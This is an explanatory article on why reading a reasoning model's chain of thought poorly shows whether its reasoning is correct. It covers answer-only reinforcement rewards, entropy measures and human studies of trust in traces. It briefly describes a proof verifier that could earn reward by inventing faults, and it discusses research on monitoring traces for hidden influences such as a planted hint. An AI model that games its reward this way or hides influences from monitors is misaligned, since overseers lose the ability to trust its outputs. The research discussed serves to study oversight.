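# Why reading a model's chain of thought does not reliably show whether its reasoning is correct

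## What a reasoning trace is and what "correct" can mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. On a mathematics problem, the trace tends to include false starts, checks and second attempts. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, traces run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands (a token is a word or a piece of a word). People read traces because they often have no independent way to check the answer, and the trace looks like the argument for it. How far the trace can be treated as that argument depends on how the model produces it and on what the reader means by "correct".

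### How a model writes a trace

A model generates its reasoning trace and its answer by the same procedure. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for the model described in *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Only a convention separates the trace from the answer. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential account of how to train a reasoning model, the template includes instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another.

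Because each new token depends on the earlier ones, a model can use a partial result from line 3 of its trace when it writes line 40. It can also use a false partial result this way, since nothing in the procedure checks whether the result is true.

### What the training rewards

Models learn to write useful traces mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 16 outputs per question for their first model, R1-Zero. Half the score was for accuracy, meaning whether the final answer matched the known answer or the code passed its tests. The other half was for format, mainly whether the reasoning was inside its tags. The researchers deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself. Final-answer accuracy on a 2024 competition mathematics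 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The details of the scoring matter for anyone who reads the result. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $A_i$ is the output's "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and we ignore format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That number applies to the whole output. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes step-by-step feedback because GRPO sends the same signal to every step, good or bad. A wrong step in a trace that ends in the right answer therefore gets +1.73 too. Over many samples,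 training does discourage steps that tend to lead to wrong answers, which is why the method works at all, but it doesn't discourage wrong steps that leave the answer unaffected.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the recipe for Kimi K1.5, another Chinese model, also judges traces largely by their final answers, and that neither recipe uses the known methods for grading individual steps. *Structure Over Scale* (November 2026) still describes the standard method as using a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer.

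Some rewards apply to the trace itself. DeepSeek first trained the full R1 model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking. It then added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This reward made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A later stage also scored the whole output, including the trace, for harmful content. None of these steps graded the logic, so when an R1 trace reads as fluent and humanlike, that is partly because DeepSeek trained for those qualities separately from correct answers.

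Some published training recipes reward more than the final answer. *DeepSeek-V4* describes rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify and uses a model to score other outputs against a written rubric. The clearest example is the system for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue there that a model can reach the right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. They therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs for rigor at 1, 0.5 or 0, and rewarded the proof-writing model with those grades. They also needed a second verifier to check the first, which could otherwise earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. Grading the steps is possible, but it takes much more machinery than checking a final answer. Companies that keep their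 recipes private may grade steps more widely.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Take a small problem: write 16/64 in lowest terms. The answer is 1/4. Here are three traces a model might produce.

| Trace | Written steps | Final answer | Answer correct? | Steps sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the fraction is 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Strike out the 6 above and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes | No |
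| C | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the fraction is 1/4 | 4 | No | Yes |

Answer correctness means that the model's final answer matches the known right answer. Trace validity means that the written steps are a sound derivation of the model's final answer. Trace B reaches the correct answer through an invalid rule, which would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. In trace C, every calculation is correct, but the model then writes down the wrong answer. It is more useful to score the steps and the stated answer separately, although strictly the whole of trace C is invalid because its steps do not derive "4".

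Puduppully and colleagues test the validity of traces directly, using synthetic school arithmetic problems. Their program checks that every quantity in a trace is defined before it is used, that each definition uses the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends at the quantity to be found. It separately checks whether the stated answer is correct. Even in these problems, correct answers sometimes come with invalid traces. Traces in ordinary prose can't be checked mechanically in this way, so researchers seldom test their validity directly and mostly check the answer instead.

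Faithfulness is a separate property: whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Trace A could be unfaithful. The fraction 16/64 is a stock example of lucky cancelling, so a model may have memorized "1/4" from its training text and written out the division without using it to get the answer. Trace B could be faithful, if the model did get its answer by striking out the sixes. The table has no column for faithfulness because it can't be determined from the text alone.

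Researchers can get at part of it by experiment. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace off after its first $k$ tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. With $p_T$ as the probability after all $T$ tokens, their score is

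$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are when each describes a yes-or-no outcome. A score near zero means the answer was as good as settled before the trace began. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with answer-only rewards on 40 puzzle tasks. The score fell on 19 of the 40 and finished below 0.1 on 18. It rose dependably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. The model is tiny by current standards, and it could do many of the puzzles without any written reasoning, so the figures say little about a frontier model on a hard proof. They do establish that better answers need not bring greater reliance on the trace. Nor would a high score prove faithfulness, since a model can depend on a text that misdescribes what it is doing.

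A reader's verdict on one of the three does not carry over to the others. For example, someone who spots the bad step in trace B and rejects the answer is right that the trace is flawed but has rejected a correct answer.

### Token entropy, and what a reader can see

Other cues come from the probabilities behind the words. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

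$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and the result is in bits. Say the model has just written "64 ÷ 16 =" and puts 0.97 on "4" and 0.01 on each of three other digits. Then $H = 0.97 \times 0.044 + 3 \times 0.01 \times 6.644$, or about 0.24 bits. At the start of the next sentence it puts 0.25 on each of "So", "Then", "Now" and "Wait". Now $H = 4 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 2$ bits. The minimum is zero, when one token has all the probability; an even spread over 128,000 tokens would give about 17 bits. (With natural logarithms, every value shrinks by a factor of about 0.69.)

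Both figures measure how uncertain the model is about the next token, not whether the sentence is true. The second is high partly because "So" and "Then" would work equally well. A model that puts a probability of 0.97 on a wrong digit has the same low entropy as if the digit were right.

The text of a reasoning trace also doesn't show entropy. A reader who sees the word "So" cannot tell whether it had a probability of 0.97 or 0.25. Finding out requires the model's output probabilities, which anyone running an open model can record but customers of a closed model often cannot get. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for GPT-5 series models: log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

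Readers often cannot see the trace itself, either. As of late 2026, OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request. Google's developer interface also outputs only summaries of the raw thoughts, according to *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide for developers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide to Claude, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that the newest models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. A "wait" or a "maybe" in such a summary may therefore be the summarizer's word. The length of a trace is easier to find out, because OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens a model used.

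### Scoring a cue

A cue is any feature of a trace that a reader might take as a sign of right or wrong reasoning. To test a cue, researchers use it to score each trace, with higher scores meant to indicate a correct answer, and measure how well the scores rank the traces. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace in which the correct trace has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

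Suppose a cue gives three correct traces scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace, the cue scores the correct trace higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect cue gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect traces tend to score higher than correct ones.

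Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, prefer AUROC because it depends only on how answers are ranked, so it can compare cues on different scales, such as a token count and a phrase like "highly likely". It also gives no credit for confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and labels every answer "70% sure" is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is 0.5.

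A within-question comparison, which compares correct and incorrect traces for the same question, helps guard against misreading such a score. Without it, a cue such as trace length may appear to predict mistakes only because hard questions can lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

The base rate is the share of answers that are correct, before considering any cue. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer without reading the trace is also right 90% of the time, so a cue has to improve on that to be useful.

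AUROC also requires a pair to rank, but a person deciding whether to trust an answer usually has a single trace and has to say yes or no. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for them to solve, together with an AI's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Some participants also saw the raw trace, which came from DeepSeek's R1 because closed models do not release theirs. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, so accepting everything would score 50%. The experiment therefore measures how often a reader with one trace and no answer key judges an answer correctly.

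## What happens when people judge traces by reading them

A reader with one trace and no answer key must look for signs of correct reasoning in the text alone. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) looked for such signs in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, but they also knew which answers were right and had the token entropies. They still concluded that reading individual traces was not enough to separate good ones from bad.

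### Six traces read closely

They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and averaged the token entropy within each step. Then they marked every step whose average was more than two standard deviations above its trace's mean, and read the marked steps.

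In Question 6, the twelve letters A to L are randomly paired to form six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the words are then listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. Qwen3-8B got this right in one trace and wrong in another.

The correct trace has 15 marked steps, and several of them look bad. One reads "Wait, this is conflicting with our previous thought. What's going on here?" Another reads "But how does G factor into this?" In a third, the model checks whether a probability agrees with an earlier result. The incorrect trace has 7 marked steps, and none of them opens with "Wait". One correctly gives the number of ways to pair the letters as 10,395. Another is just a heading, "Total Number of Pairings". Someone who saw only these two lists could easily mistake the incorrect trace for the correct one.

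A short solution helps in judging the marked steps. There are $12!/(2^6 \cdot 6!) = 10{,}395$ possible pairings, and the last word is the one whose first letter comes latest in the alphabet. If G is the first letter of that word, none of H to L can start a word. G takes one of those five as its partner, the other four find partners among A to F in $6 \cdot 5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 = 360$ ways, and the two leftover letters pair with each other, which makes 1,800 pairings. If G is the second letter of the last word, every word starts with a letter before G, so the six first letters are A to F and the last word is FG. The other letters can pair up in $5! = 120$ ways. The probability is therefore 1,920/10,395, or 128/693.

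One marked step in the incorrect trace looks like part of the mistake. It lists B, D and F as possible values of a letter M, apparently G's partner when G comes second, although only F is possible. The wording gives no sign of the error. The step begins "As before" and states a rule about even numbers in a neutral tone. The entropy method marked this step, but it also marked the correct count of pairings and the heading, so a reader has to do the mathematics to find out which of them is wrong.

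Gwak and colleagues observed from traces like these that entropy varies a lot in both correct and incorrect traces, that transition words such as "but", "alternatively" and "wait" can be more frequent in the correct trace, and that an incorrect trace can be concise, with fewer steps. Question 6 fits the observation about transition words but does not support the one about length, since the last marked step is number 345 in the incorrect trace and 245 in the correct one. In the other two questions in the appendix, 11 and 17, the marked steps do end earlier in the incorrect trace.

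Expressions of doubt also don't reliably show whether a trace is correct. The incorrect trace for Question 11 contains "So, where is the mistake?" and a suspicion of an error in the analysis. Rejecting traces that express doubt would therefore work on Question 11, but it would lead a reader to the wrong judgment on Question 6.

Three questions with two traces each are enough to refute a rule of the form "a trace that contradicts itself has gone wrong", but they can't show how often such a rule fails or whether it does better than guessing over thousands of traces. The number of marked steps is also a poor measure of how uncertain the model was overall, because the threshold depends on each trace's own mean and spread. If the step entropies followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of the steps would be above the threshold whether the model was very confident or very unsure. Gwak and colleagues gave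 up on interpreting single peaks and turned to the shape of entropy over the whole trace.

### Judging answers with and without the trace

Specialists who read contest mathematics already knowing the answers are an unusual case. The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment were not given the correct answers. The experiment divided 125 people into five groups of 25. A comparison group saw only the question and the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of four things: R1's full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote these arguments after the answer had been produced. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment, so they had some reason to look closely.

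| Shown with the question and answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

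The share of right answers that people accept is called recall. "False trust" is Palod and colleagues' name for the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. The column for wrong answers accepted follows from accuracy and recall. Half the answers in the test were wrong, so accuracy is the plain average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which gives

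$$\text{wrong accepted} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

People who read the full trace accepted 55.2% of the wrong answers (1 + 0.760 − 1.208). In a separate table in the paper, with slightly different totals, the figure is 54.0% for people who read the trace and 54.2% for people who didn't see one.

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for the trace do not fully support this. A text that persuaded without informing would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts and push false trust toward 50%, the share of wrong answers in the test. With the trace, acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, and false trust fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. The description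 fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points. Palod and colleagues also credit only the two-sided arguments with reducing false trust while keeping accuracy up, but their table shows lower false trust and higher accuracy in all four groups that had something to read.

The evidence for the opposite conclusion is weak. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the gap in accuracy between the trace and the bare answer is about 13 judgments. Luck alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five if all the judgments were independent, which is a generous assumption because each person made eight. The results section reports no significance tests. The rise in acceptance of right answers is less likely to be luck, with a chance of about one in fifty on the same assumption. The trace probably did make people more willing to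 accept right answers, but it is unclear whether it helped them tell right from wrong, and there is no sign that it helped them catch mistakes.

After each judgment, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People in the trace group said yes 56.5% of the time. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. Accepted wrong answers therefore made up 38.1% of these cases (0.867 × 0.439), accepted right answers made up 48.6%, and correct rejections made up 7.2% (55.8 − 48.6). These figures imply that when participants found the trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones.

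By the same calculation, when people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. About 55% of answers were right when people found the trace helpful, compared with 44% when they didn't. Helpfulness was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, but people treated it as much stronger evidence. Participants were asked about helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

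The trace's effect on accuracy also varied with how familiar people were with the problem. People who said they could not solve the question were 46.7% accurate with the answer alone and 58.9% accurate with the trace. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were 80.0% accurate with the answer alone and 63.6% accurate with the trace. Few participants can have known the answers to problems this hard, so the second comparison is weak. Still, it is consistent with the fact that someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the trace to judge the answer.

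The even split of right and wrong answers is also artificial. If 90% of the answers were right and the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, readers who saw the trace would judge about 73% of answers correctly and readers who saw only the answer about 60%. Accepting every answer would score 90%. Real readers would presumably trust a better model more, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much accuracy a careful reader can lose by rejecting right answers.

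### Short traces with one planted error

Reading works much better when the trace is short and the mistake is a definite false statement. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 participants look for errors in GPT-5's solutions to questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The solutions averaged about four steps. The researchers started with solutions that reached the right answer and planted one mistake in some of them, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. When the solution was a plain step-by-step chain of thought, participants picked out the faulty step in 95.5% of the altered traces and reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound ones.

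The layout of the text made a large difference, and participants' preferences were a poor guide to what they could check. Their most common overall favorite was a format that set out a plan and then carried it out. With that format, they found the planted error only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound traces. Participants most often named a format that broke the problem into subproblems as the one that made errors easiest to locate. With that format, they found the planted error 90.5% of the time but had the highest rate of false alarms, 20.8%.

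The 95.5% is close to a best case because the instructions told people to look for an error and the researchers chose mistakes that sit in one identifiable place. Participants also saw six versions of a solution to the same problem in a row, some altered and some not, so a changed number may have stood out by comparison. Each percentage rests on at most 50 judgments, since each participant judged each format only once in this task.

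*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested both human readers and models on flawed reasoning chains and found that missing steps were harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts. A reader can point to a contradiction in the text, but has to know what should have been there to notice an omission. The incorrect trace for Question 6 is also hard to judge because it has at least 345 steps, and the model may later correct an error that a reader finds in it.

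Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues agreed little on how the steps of a solution fitted together, even when there were only four. When they named the step in a plain chain of thought that led most directly to the answer, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When they named the steps that supplied supporting facts, their agreement was 0.07.

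### Which sentence led to which

When readers disagree in this way, it is unclear whether any of them is right. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, could check because they tested on the models themselves which sentences influenced later ones. They used traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy school arithmetic problems and treated each sentence as a step. To test whether an early sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the early sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could change the result. Another model then compared the old and new sentences. If their meanings clearly differed, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one.

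Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions built from these tests. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing. The average score was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A background in science or engineering made no significant difference, nor did frequent use of AI or more time spent on a question. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same option, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

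One example shows why the task is so hard. A problem says that a man runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week, and asks for his weekly total. Early in its trace, the model restates these facts and then writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," appears a few sentences later. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed the target, and the model instead began to talk about what it should find first. Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the sprint length, which a reader would naturally pick as the source, left the target intact, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

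The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Without the "Hmm", a model may make the same points in a different order and mention the length of the sprint a sentence or two later. The measure would count this as a causal influence, though few readers would call it a reason for the answer. Scores also differed between models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen3's, which is below the rate expected from guessing. The 29% averages these two quite different results, so it may not carry over to other models.

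Levy and colleagues did not measure whether people can spot wrong answers, since both models had solved every problem in the test. A participant could miss every dependency and still confirm that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540. The low scores undermine diagnoses made from reading alone, such as "the model got this wrong because of what it assumed in step 12". Such a diagnosis is a claim about what the model's later text depended on, and readers in this study were hardly better than chance at judging that, even on primary-school arithmetic.

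People who regularly read traces report similar trouble. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models read a trace that contained errors and answered a survey about it. Several complained about the trace's length. Four could not follow how the premises led to the conclusions, particularly where the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some set the trace aside and checked its claims with a web search or against what they already knew. The sample was small, and the researchers used the survey to choose features for a tool, so it is better evidence of which difficulties readers have than of how common those difficulties are.

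The tool, ReasonDiag, flags suspect steps and draws lines from each conclusion back to its premises. Chen and colleagues then interviewed 16 people who had used it on two traces, one of them with 97 steps. Participants rated the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. One participant traced a wrong answer about baseball statistics back to a figure the model had first given from memory, marked as uncertain, and later treated as established fact without confirming it. A patient reader might have found this error in the plain text. Another participant remarked that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning", even with the step highlighted. Nobody in the interviews worked from plain text for comparison, so the ratings don't show how much the tool helped.

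### The case for reading

Many safety researchers read traces for another purpose, to learn what a model is doing or is about to do, and they have good reason to value traces for that. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues call "just read the chain of thought" one of the best safety techniques available. They say it works so well that researchers struggle to show that more elaborate methods improve on it. The team therefore built nine tasks on which those methods might do better.

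In some tasks, the reader sees part of a trace and has to predict the model's behavior, such as whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. In others, the reader has to detect an outside influence. In one of these, the prompt includes a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and the reader must decide from a single trace whether the model deferred to the professor or would have chosen that answer anyway. The researchers determine which is true by running the model many times with and without the remark.

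GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, read the traces in these tests, so the results don't measure human skill. Newer models have since overtaken it. The researchers compared it with simple classifiers that used either word frequencies in the trace or the internal activations of the model that wrote it. Each method's score was the share of positive cases it identified multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly rejected, so a coin toss would score 0.25. On the professor task, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 with no examples to learn from, while the best classifier scored 0.66. When the questions changed to everyday physical problems, GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.46, and a classifier that used activations had the highest score, 0.67.

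GPT-5.2 did badly when it read traces to predict when the model would stop. Asked for a yes-or-no answer, it said yes in at least 97% of cases, although yes was correct in only half. Classifiers trained on activations reached AUROCs above 0.90 on the same task, so the activations contained the relevant information. The classifiers beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. That count doesn't show how well reading works in general, because Ivanova and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 did poorly when the material changed.

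In an early version of their professor task, the professor's suggestion could be wrong. Monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96 on this version, mostly because a capable monitor could check whether the model had answered correctly and infer the professor's influence from that. The researchers had to make the suggestion always correct to remove this shortcut. Judging the answer was easy for a monitor that could work out the question itself, which the participants recruited by Palod and colleagues could seldom do.

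## Uncertainty measured along the trace

A reader who can't solve a problem might try to use the model's uncertainty to judge its reasoning, for example by plotting token entropy along the trace. Some peaks in the plot mark places where the reasoning went wrong, but peaks can also have other causes, so researchers have turned from single peaks to measures of the whole curve.

### What one spike can mean

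Gwak and colleagues point out that entropy can be high because the model is usefully exploring alternatives or because it is confused. Low entropy can likewise occur with either justified confidence or early commitment to a wrong path.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) compares two traces by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, on problems that differed only in a name and the size of a die. Both problems asked how much more likely one event was than another. In both traces, the model correctly worked out probabilities of 50% and 25% and considered comparing them by difference or by ratio. It answered one problem with the difference, 25%, which was the expected answer, and the other with the ratio, 200%.

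In the wrong trace, uncertainty rose at the sentence where the model chose the ratio, to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But that trace had many earlier peaks, and the correct trace also had peaks, including one where the model settled on the difference. The largest relative peaks in both traces came at the opening and at the heading "Final Answer". A reader who didn't already know that choosing the ratio was the mistake would have to check every peak to find it.

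### Scoring a whole trace

Averaged over many traces from the 2025 AIME, the contest that includes Question 6, the curves for right and wrong answers do look different. Gwak and colleagues found that entropy in correct traces fluctuated at first, steadied, and then decayed toward zero. In incorrect traces it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional sharp spikes. To score a single trace, they start from the average entropy of each step:

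$$ID_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{t=1}^{M_i} H_t$$

Here step $i$ has $M_i$ tokens, and $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. They then rescale the values within each trace so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and take the variance of the rescaled values $ID'_i$ over all $N$ steps:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(ID'_i - \mu)^2$$

where $\mu$ is their mean. Suppose a trace has five steps with entropies of 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rescaled values are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, and the variance is about 0.14. A trace with ten times as much entropy at every step would have the same variance, because rescaling removes the overall level. So would the same five steps in reverse order, with the uncertainty near the end. And one extreme spike can lower the variance by squeezing all the other steps toward zero: with 99 steps at 0 and one at 1, it is only 0.01. A high variance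 therefore means that the trace has many steps at both high and low entropy, not that it has a dramatic peak.

Their other measure counts abrupt changes between neighboring steps. With $\Delta_i = ID'_i - ID'_{i-1}$, a change counts as abrupt when it lies more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change:

$$|\Delta_i - \mu_\Delta| > 3\sigma_\Delta$$

A trace whose uncertainty jumps constantly has a large $\sigma_\Delta$ and may have no abrupt changes by this rule. The count also isn't divided by the number of steps, so choosing the trace with the fewest abrupt changes tends to favor shorter ones. If the changes were normally distributed, about 0.27% of them would be abrupt, or on average 0.8 in a trace of 300 steps and 2.7 in a trace of 1,000.

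### Choosing one trace out of five

Gwak and colleagues tested these measures by best-of-N selection. They sampled five traces per question and kept the one that each measure ranked highest, so the test compares traces for the same question. The table shows accuracy for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, and for Qwen3-8B. BRUMO and HMMT are university-run contests for students.

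| Trace kept | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, BRUMO | Qwen3-8B, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Fewest abrupt changes | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Most abrupt changes | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Highest variance | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Lowest variance | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Highest Self-Certainty | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
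| Lowest average entropy | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Each contest has 30 questions, so one question changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rise from 0.40 to 0.53 equals about four more correct answers, and the gap between the traces with the fewest abrupt changes and those with the most is eight questions. That is a sizable effect, although the three runs behind each average all used the same 30 questions. For Qwen3-8B, the rise from 0.67 to 0.69 or 0.70 on the AIME is one question at most.

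Low entropy alone was a poor guide to correctness for the stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Keeping its lowest-entropy trace cut AIME accuracy from 0.67 to 0.60, and accuracy fell to 0.56 when there were ten traces to choose from. This further drop is what one would expect if some of the model's most confident traces were wrong.

The results reported by Gwak and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that their measures consistently beat selection by confidence or entropy. Self-Certainty, a rival score that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread, did better than their measures for Qwen3-8B on BRUMO and HMMT. It also did better on the AIME for two smaller models in the same family, with 0.45 against 0.41 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.73 against 0.69 for Qwen3-4B.

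The number of abrupt changes is also more consistently related to accuracy than variance is. Across three models and four mathematics tests, traces with the fewest abrupt changes were more accurate than those with the most in ten of the twelve combinations and tied in the other two. High-variance traces were less accurate than low-variance ones in five of the twelve. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on HMMT, for example, accuracy was 0.18 for traces with the highest variance and 0.27 for those with the lowest.

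The abrupt-change count has the better record, but other results weaken it. In a separate comparison of thresholds from two to five standard deviations, Qwen3-8B did better on HMMT with the most abrupt changes than with the fewest at every threshold. That comparison also gives R1-Distill-Qwen-7B an AIME accuracy of 0.40 for the fewest changes, while the main results give 0.57 for the same random seed and threshold. Changing the definition of a step also reversed the variance result for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME. When traces were split at words such as "but" and "wait" instead of at blank lines, accuracy was 0.27 for the highest variance and 0.43 for the lowest.

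Another experiment suggests that the uncertainty curve can look better without the reasoning improving. Gwak and colleagues asked two models to solve AIME problems as if explaining them to a listener. Variance rose by about 6% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while abrupt changes fell by 29% and 18%. Both measures moved in the direction associated with correct answers, yet accuracy fell by four points in each model. That drop amounts to about one question, so it is weak evidence of harm, but accuracy showed no sign of the improvement expected from the curves.

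A reader can also conclude little about a single trace from its number of abrupt changes. In the examples that Gwak and colleagues print, the trace with the most abrupt changes and the trace with the fewest both reach the right answer, although the first is repetitive and confused and the second is simple and direct.

### Counting spikes over many traces

The correct trace for Question 6 had about twice as many high-entropy steps as the incorrect one. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern over large numbers of traces. It counted a spike whenever entropy changed by more than 0.7 from one token to the next. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, correct solutions averaged 49.3 spikes and incorrect ones 82.0, about 1.7 times as many. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the averages were 36.9 and 133.8, about 3.6 times as many.

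The difference is large by the usual standards of statistics. Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, was 1.03 for the first model and 0.97 for the second. To see what this means for telling traces apart, suppose that both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Draw one incorrect and one correct trace at random. The difference between their spike counts has an average of $d\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the chance that the incorrect trace has more spikes is

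$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $d = 1$ this gives $\Phi(0.707)$, or about 0.76. In roughly a quarter of pairs, then, the correct trace has more spikes. A pair like the one from Question 6 is an ordinary exception and doesn't contradict the average.

A reader with only one trace does worse. Under the same assumptions, a cutoff halfway between the two averages misclassifies 31% of correct traces and 31% of incorrect ones. The reader would also need to know where to put the cutoff, which Zhu and colleagues say varies between models.

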